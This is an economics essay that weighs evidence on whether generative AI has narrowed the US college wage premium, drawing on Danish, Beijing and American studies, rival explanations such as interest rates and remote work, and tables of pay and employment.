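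Ivan Yotzov and co-authors surveyed firms in Britain, the United States, Germany and Australia and found wide use of generative AI but little perceived effect on employment. But managers who report no change in total staff could still be hiring fewer beginners. *Graduate labour market remains buoyant, although degree apprentices enjoy greater pay growth* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a median starting salary of £31,000 on the graduate schemes of 46 employers in September 2025. Pay on these schemes has grown more slowly than pay for degree apprentices, who study while they work. Many of those apprentices will also end up with degrees, so the difference in pay growth is better evidence of competition between routes into work than of the value of a degree.

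### Danish workers who use chatbots

Most American wage studies infer AI's effect from the tasks in an occupation, but Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers in Denmark whether they used AI. They surveyed people in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers, in late 2023 and again in late 2024. About 25,000 people answered each time, and Statistics Denmark linked their answers to monthly records of pay and hours.

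Chatbot use depended heavily on the employer. Where the employer encouraged it, supplied a chatbot and trained staff, 93% of workers had used one at work and 28% did so daily. Where the employer did none of these, the figures were 41% and 7%.

Workers who used chatbots earned more than similar colleagues who didn't, by about 9% if their employer encouraged use and 4% if it didn't. But they had the same lead before ChatGPT existed, and neither group's pay or hours changed relative to non-users' after November 2022. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) first reported this result, and its estimates then ruled out average effects above 1%, according to FlowingData (2025). The March 2026 version, with records to December 2024, rules out effects above 2%. Even daily users and people who say AI saves them more than an hour a day show no gain or loss.

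The Danish study does not compare graduates with non-graduates, so the premium could have changed even if the average effect was zero. In the United States, Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimate that four years of college lost about 2.2 log points of value in exposed occupations. Suppose the premium fell by the same amount among Danish chatbot users, half of them graduates. If graduates lost 1.1 points and the others gained 1.1, average pay would not change. If graduates lost 2.2 points and the others lost nothing, the average would fall by only 1.1 points, which is within the 2% margin.

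Like any difference-in-differences estimate, the Danish one would also miss an effect that users and non-users share, such as employers valuing a degree less throughout accountancy. Humlum and Vestergaard think such spillovers are unlikely to be large, partly because the 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark stayed at about 20%. That is evidence against a large effect on total pay in these occupations, but pay could still have shifted between workers with different levels of education.

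Employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as it did in American payroll records. The fall was no greater at Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, whereas Hosseini and Lichtinger found that American firms adopting AI cut junior jobs by about 9%. The results may differ because the American study counted as adopters only the few firms that had advertised for AI specialists, while about 43% of Danish workers surveyed said their employer encouraged chatbots. Cuts at a few heavy adopters could be too small to detect in such a broad group. And if employers everywhere hired fewer beginners because they expected AI to improve, comparing adopters with other firms would show no difference.

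Danish chatbot users did become more likely to switch occupations, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. Most of the additional switching was into IT support and office work, which don't require formal credentials, while moves into teaching and accountancy, which require years of study, did not increase. If chatbots do help people into better jobs, degree requirements may limit how much non-graduates gain.

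### Advertised wages in Beijing

Among studies outside the United States, *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether AI lowers the reward for education. The researchers collected nearly 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. They had five language models rate how exposed each occupation is to AI, then averaged exposure, advertised pay and required education in each neighbourhood.

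After ChatGPT's release, advertised wages in neighbourhoods with one standard deviation higher exposure in 2018 fell by about 14% relative to those in other neighbourhoods. The estimate accounts for Beijing's technology crackdown, the pandemic and the property slump. The gap was 17.5% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024, when it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. These effects are large compared with the Danish ones, but advertisements cover only new jobs, where Azar and colleagues also found the biggest losses in the United States.

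The result on education comes from a separate regression. In it, exposure goes with higher wages where employers ask for average or below-average education, and this advantage shrinks as the required education rises. He and colleagues give the effect of one standard deviation more exposure as

0.800 − 1.286 × education

where education is in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at about 0.6 and is negative above that. He and colleagues conclude that AI helps less educated workers with tasks they could not do before and competes with what the most educated already know.

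This is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. The regression pools all seven years, five of which came before 2023, so the pattern may describe what Beijing employers paid before they used chatbots. The magnitudes are also hard to believe. If the outcome is log wages, a coefficient of 0.800 means that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure more than doubles pay. The education measure is crude too, because it counts an advertisement with no stated requirement as zero years of schooling.

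He and colleagues tested whether wages fell more after 2022 in exposed neighbourhoods where employers demanded more education. The estimate of −0.135 suggests they did, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The Beijing data are therefore consistent with a falling return to education but don't establish one.

### AI use and the premium across countries

No one has yet done a good test of whether the premium has fallen further in countries that use AI more. Denmark and the United States would be useful to compare, because their workers took up chatbots at similar rates but the two countries set pay differently. However, the Danish study doesn't report a premium. England's official figures end in 2024.

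The effect would also be hard to detect. American estimates suggest that AI exposure had lowered the premium by about 1.4 log points by 2026. If the effect is proportional to use, the premium would have fallen by about 0.7 points less in a country that used AI half as much as the United States. Rounding English salaries to the nearest £500 can shift the measured gap by up to 1.4 points, and differences in graduate supply or minimum wages could shift it by far more. A convincing test would need unrounded pay data for many countries, a common definition of a graduate, and comparable measures of AI use at work.

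## How to tell an AI-driven fall from the older trend

The American premium would probably have slipped after 2022 even without AI chatbots, because the number of graduates was still growing and demand for them had slowed. The Cleveland Fed projects that the premium would fall from 89% to 76% by 2042 if technology favoured neither graduates nor other workers and the supply of graduates kept growing as it has since 2000. Graduates' share of all labour, weighted by pay, would rise from 50% to 60% over the same period.

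That is 7.1 log points in 20 years, or just under 0.4 a year. Azar and colleagues report an average fall of 1.3 a year from 2022 to 2026, more than three times as fast. Both series compare people who have at least a bachelor's degree with everyone else, but the Cleveland Fed uses the weekly pay of full-time, year-round workers aged 16 to 70. Azar and colleagues use the hourly pay of workers aged 16 to 64, according to The College Investor's *Student Debt Hit $1.86 Trillion* (2026).

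The baseline also depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between graduates and other workers. Suppose the relative supply of graduates rises from 1.0 to 1.5 over 20 years and relative demand does not grow. The premium then falls by 100 × ln(1.5)/σ log points. If σ is 5, that is 8.1 log points, or about 0.4 a year. If σ is 1.5, it is 27 log points, or 1.35 a year, which matches the recent fall even if AI has no effect.

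But relative supply was already growing at about that rate before 2022, and the premium barely moved, so demand must have been growing too. Anyone who prefers the low elasticity still has to explain why demand stopped growing when it did.

Other baselines fall more slowly or not at all. Katz finds a flat premium from 2015, which would make the whole recent fall a departure from trend. *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* uses a technology-ageing model that leaves out AI. In that model, the premium starts falling in the 2010s and loses half of its earlier 32% rise by 2080, or roughly a quarter of a point a year.

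Over four years, the Cleveland Fed's projection accounts for about 1.4 of the 5.1 log points. Azar and colleagues estimate that AI exposure accounts for another 1.4. Adding the two leaves 2.3 unexplained, but they may overlap. New graduates mostly look for office and professional jobs, so a growing supply of them would hold down pay in the same occupations that are highly exposed to AI.

### Other causes since 2020

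After the pandemic, employers short of staff quickly raised pay in low-wage jobs. David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found in 2023 that less educated workers had made the fastest gains. Poleg's *Lower-Wage Workers Lost Their Raise Lead* follows the hourly pay of the same people from one year to the next. The median raise in the lowest-paid quarter of workers peaked at 8.0% in October 2022 and had fallen to 3.5% by June 2026, below the 4.0% in the highest-paid quarter.

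By other measures, the turn came earlier. *Rising Inequality at the Bottom* (O'Trakoun, 2026) reports that weekly earnings in the bottom tenth have grown more slowly than the median since 2023. EPI's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled* reports that low-wage workers' real pay fell by 0.3% in 2025, while middle and high earners made modest gains.

These dates fit a narrowing in 2021 and 2022 much better than one that continued into 2026. Tanzi's *Americans with a college degree saw wages decline the most* gives some evidence of an early narrowing. It reports New York Fed data in which real median pay in 2022 fell by 7.4% for people with a bachelor's degree and rose by 6% for people with only a high-school diploma. Those changes would cut the premium from about 73% to 52% in a single year, which is hard to believe. The official medians for workers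 over 25 also show the gap widening in 2022.

Low-paid workers and workers without degrees are also different groups. About 60 of every 100 workers have no degree, so at least 35 of those 60 must earn more than the bottom quarter of workers. Electricians and machinists could keep making gains even though the boom in restaurants and warehouses has ended.

Another possible explanation is that technology companies have hired less since 2022 because they hired so many people before then. According to Advisor Perspectives, employment grew between 2019 and 2022 by 53% at Microsoft, 60% at Alphabet, 93% at Amazon, 94% at Meta and 110% at Salesforce. Hill considers the Census Bureau's study of college majors stronger evidence for AI but thinks it doesn't rule out this explanation.

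If employers were only undoing a hiring boom, young people's employment in exposed jobs should have returned to its 2019 level and stayed there. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tests this with CPS data, comparing 22-to-25-year-olds with people aged 30 to 49, and the most exposed fifth of occupations with the rest. Young people's relative employment was about 11% below its 2019 level, but the margin of error runs from a 24% loss to a 4% gain. Two other measures of exposure give losses of 6 to 7%, also within the margin of error. The CPS estimates therefore lean against a simple return to normal but are too imprecise to rule it out.

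In any case, the correction is too small to explain much of the premium's fall. Computing and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of employment. Even if all of those workers had degrees, they would be about 8.5% of graduates, and a 10% pay cut for all of them would lower graduates' average pay by 0.9 log points.

Rising interest rates may explain some of what looks like an effect of AI. The Federal Reserve began raising rates eight months before ChatGPT's release. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank and colleagues find that the rising risk of unemployment in exposed occupations tracks the Fed's policy rate. Exposure appears to have a large effect after November 2022 when they leave the rate out of their regression, but the effect is no longer statistically significant when they allow exposed jobs to respond differently to the rate than other jobs.

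A simple before-and-after comparison estimates

true effect of AI + b × (average rate after − average rate before)

where b is the extra response of exposed jobs to each percentage point on the interest rate. Suppose b is 10% and the average rate rises from 1% to 4.5%. The comparison will then show a 35% increase in risk even if AI did nothing.

Frank and colleagues also consider whether an earlier AI tool, GitHub's Copilot, could explain the early start. Copilot, which completes lines of computer code, became publicly available in June 2022. But the risk also rose early in office support, engineering and legal work, where hardly anyone would have used Copilot.

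High interest rates don't easily explain what happened after they peaked. Frank and colleagues' claims data end in October 2025, but in the payroll records the gap among young workers kept widening after the peak, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap after controlling for sensitivity to interest rates. High rates also hurt construction, which employs few graduates, so their effect on the college premium could go either way.

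According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), jobs exposed to AI tend to be more sensitive to the state of the economy. An ordinary slowdown can therefore look like displacement by AI.

Remote work could lower the premium without any fall in demand for graduates, if people accept less pay in return for working at home. Suppose 40% of graduates and 10% of other workers accept 5% less pay for this. The premium would fall by about 1.5 log points, though nobody would be worse off. Remote work can also make it easier to send jobs abroad and, as the New York Fed's researchers argue, harder to train beginners. The payroll gap remains after controlling for remote work and outsourcing, but *The Capability Transfer* (2026) quotes the European Central Bank's view that existing evidence does not yet allow economists to attribute young people's difficulties to either AI or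 remote work.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Start | Whose pay changes | Jobs and ages most affected | Pay and employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 2023 or later, growing with use | Graduates' weakens, as does that of non-graduates in exposed jobs | Office and professional jobs, especially beginners | Both fall in exposed jobs |
| More graduates, neutral technology | About 2000, gradual | Graduates' weakens slowly | All graduate jobs and ages | Graduates' relative pay falls while their employment grows |
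| Low-wage pay boom | 2020–2021, fading from 2023 | Non-graduates' strengthens | Service and warehouse jobs, especially the young | Pay rises; employment falls if workers are scarce |
| Technology hiring correction | 2022, ending once firms are back to normal size | Some graduates' weakens | Computing, especially beginners | Both fall |
| Higher interest rates | March 2022, reversing as rates fall | Weakens for both groups in sensitive industries | Technology, finance, property and construction, especially new hires | Both fall |
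| Remote work | 2020 | Graduates accept less | Jobs people can do at home | Pay falls, but employment falls only for beginners |
| Outsourcing | 2020, gradual | Graduates' weakens | Jobs people can do at home, all ages | Both fall |

Start dates only partly separate these explanations, because five of the seven begin between 2020 and 2022 and AI has no clear start date. Frank and colleagues point out that language models were improving before ChatGPT and have improved faster since, and that employers may react to what they expect AI to do. A fall in the premium that began in 2022 would count against AI, but one that began in 2024 would fit AI, the delayed effects of interest rates, and a weak job market about equally well.

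### Whose pay changed

The premium can fall because graduates' pay falls or because other workers' pay rises. According to The College Investor's account of Azar and colleagues' paper, graduates' hourly pay fell about 2% after inflation between 2022 and 2026, while other workers' rose about 3.3%. Measured in log points, the fall in graduates' pay accounts for 38% of the narrowing and the rise in other workers' pay for 62%.

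This seems to favour explanations that work through non-graduates' pay, but it treats zero growth as normal, and real wages usually rise a little. *The Chart that Explains Work in America* (Garcia and Glasner, 2026) puts median wage growth at only 0.36% a year in the long stagnation that began in the early 2000s. If both groups' pay would otherwise have grown at even that rate, graduates' pay fell short of it by about 3.5 log points and other workers' pay exceeded it by 1.8, so graduates account for two-thirds of the narrowing. If normal growth were 0.8% a year, graduates would account for all of it.

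Azar and colleagues' exposure estimate offers another way to split the fall between AI and other causes. In 2022, the average graduate's occupation had an AI exposure score of 0.473 and the average non-graduate's had 0.302, which implies pay losses of 4.1 and 2.6 log points compared with a job that has no exposure. If pay in unexposed jobs would have been the same without AI, graduates' real pay would have risen by about 2% instead of falling by 2%, and other workers' would have risen by about 6%. AI would then explain only 28% of the narrowing, because it lowered non-graduates' pay too.

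The Census Bureau's new rule for recording very high pay mostly affects graduates, so it also affects this split. The Chicago Fed reports that recorded weekly earnings for workers above the limit rose from $2,885 to more than $9,000 in some months. If any of that artificial rise remains in the estimates, graduates actually lost more than 2%.

The College Investor calls the decline in graduates' real pay the first in data going back to 1979, but this is disputable. Bengali and colleagues, who used the annual supplement and excluded people with graduate degrees, found a downward drift that began around 2000.

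The table compares official third-quarter median earnings for full-time workers over 25 to show when each group gained and lost. The figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and, for 2021 and 2022, from *Earning Outcomes Data* (2026). The price changes for the first two periods come from comparing the Bureau's current-dollar and constant-dollar figures.

| Third quarter to third quarter | Prices | High-school graduates' real pay | College graduates' real pay | Change in the gap, log points |
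|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | +8.3% | −2.1% | −2.5% | −0.4 |
| 2022–2025 | +9.3% | +3.5% | +2.7% | −0.8 |
| 2025–2026 | +3.5% | −2.1% | −3.1% | −1.0 |

From 2022 to 2025, median earnings after inflation rose for both college and high-school graduates, and rose slightly more for high-school graduates. Over the following year they fell for both groups, and fell more for college graduates. More than half of the narrowing of the college premium since 2022 came in that last year, after the low-wage boom had ended. Prices rose only a little faster than before, so the change came mainly from college graduates' pay. Their median, not adjusted for inflation, had been growing by 3.9% a year and then grew by 0.3%.

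A late fall in the premium led by weaker pay for college graduates fits AI better than it fits a shortage of low-wage workers such as waiters. But high-school graduates' pay growth also slowed, from 4.2% a year to 1.3%, which suggests a weak job market for everyone. Single quarters are also noisy, and in averages over three quarters, most of the narrowing since 2022 came from high-school graduates' pay gains.

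Poleg's figure of 4.0% for high earners is compatible with growth of 0.3% in the college median because Poleg follows people who were employed in both years. The median also changes as people join and leave the group, and low-paid beginners continually replace high-paid workers who retire.

### Whether pay and employment fell together

If employers want fewer people for a kind of work, pay and employment should both fall. Pay should also fall if more people want to do the work, but employment should then rise. Among the best-known American studies, Azar and colleagues find a fall in pay and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a fall in employment, but neither finds both. The clearest evidence of both comes from *Graduating into Disruption*, which reports lower employment and earnings among new graduates of the majors most exposed to AI.

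The Bureau's figures for full-time workers allow a rough check across the whole economy. They cover the year to the third quarter of 2026, a year in which prices rose 3.5%.

| Occupations | Change in number of workers | Change in median weekly pay, before inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Management, business and financial | −1.4% | +2.2% |
| Professional | +2.6% | +0.9% |
| Office and administrative support | −3.2% | +3.5% |
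| Service | −0.7% | +2.0% |
| Construction and extraction | −7.5% | +5.1% |
| Production | +4.0% | +7.9% |

Professional jobs, which employ many graduates, gained workers while real pay fell, which is consistent with a growing supply of labour. Construction lost workers while pay rose, as happens in a labour shortage. In production jobs, which include most factory work, both employment and pay rose, which suggests stronger demand. All three changes would narrow the college premium, and all three could happen without AI.

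Management, business and financial jobs fit an AI effect better, because employment and real pay both fell. The evidence for office support is ambiguous. Its jobs are among the most exposed to AI, and employment fell, but median pay kept up with prices, possibly because the people who left were mostly low-paid beginners.

However, the broad groups can hide changes in individual occupations. Software developers, translators and nurses all count as professionals, so AI could have reduced demand for the first two while hospitals hired more nurses. The Bureau also updates its population estimates every January, which can change the estimated number of workers in each group, so the small changes in employment may not be real.

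### Whether enough people use AI

In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily (Gallup, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 2026). In a different survey from late 2024, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 23% of respondents used AI for work weekly and 9% used it daily. About a quarter of businesses now use AI, and more than 60% of those in computing and publishing do (Census Bureau figures, reported in Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026).

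If AI lowered the premium only by lowering the pay of the people who use it, the effect would depend on how much more common AI use is among graduates than among other workers. The shares in this table are assumptions that match Gallup's totals if 40% of workers have degrees.

| Who loses pay | Share of graduates | Share of others | Pay loss needed to lower the premium by 1.4 log points | Pay loss needed for 5.1 log points |
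|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who uses AI at work | 70% | 42% | 5% | 17% |
| Daily users only | 25% | 10% | 9% | 29% |

The losses in the last column are implausible. No national wage series shows anything like them, and the Danish study of chatbot users rules out average effects above 2%. Even the smaller losses exceed that limit, although the Danish records end in 2024.

AI can also lower the pay of people who never use it. If some employers need fewer analysts because of AI, the analysts they don't hire compete for jobs elsewhere, and pay falls even at firms that don't use AI. The size of this effect depends on how much the firms that use AI have cut their demand for analysts.

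For the premium to fall by 1.4 log points, relative demand for graduates must fall by 1.4 × σ, which is 2.3 log points if σ is 1.62 and 8.4 if σ is 6. If the businesses that use AI employ half of all workers, which is possible because large firms adopt it more often, their relative demand for graduates would have to fall by about 5 log points with the lower σ or 17 with the higher. A fall of 5 is believable, since Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms adopting AI cut junior jobs by about 9%, although their senior employment kept growing. A fall of 17 would mean a much larger cut in graduate hiring than any study has found.

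If the elasticity is high, the older trend is slow and the recent fall is easy to distinguish from it, but AI could have caused the fall only through a very large effect on hiring. If the elasticity is low, a modest effect of AI could have caused the fall, but so could a modest change in anything else that affects demand for graduates.

Any effect of AI should also have grown as more people used it. If the effect were proportional to daily use, it would have nearly doubled between late 2024 and late 2026. The relative fall in starting pay in exposed jobs did grow over those years, and the gap in official median pay narrowed fastest in the latest year. But the relative fall in official median pay across exposed occupations was largest in 2024 and then shrank, even as AI use grew and the models improved.
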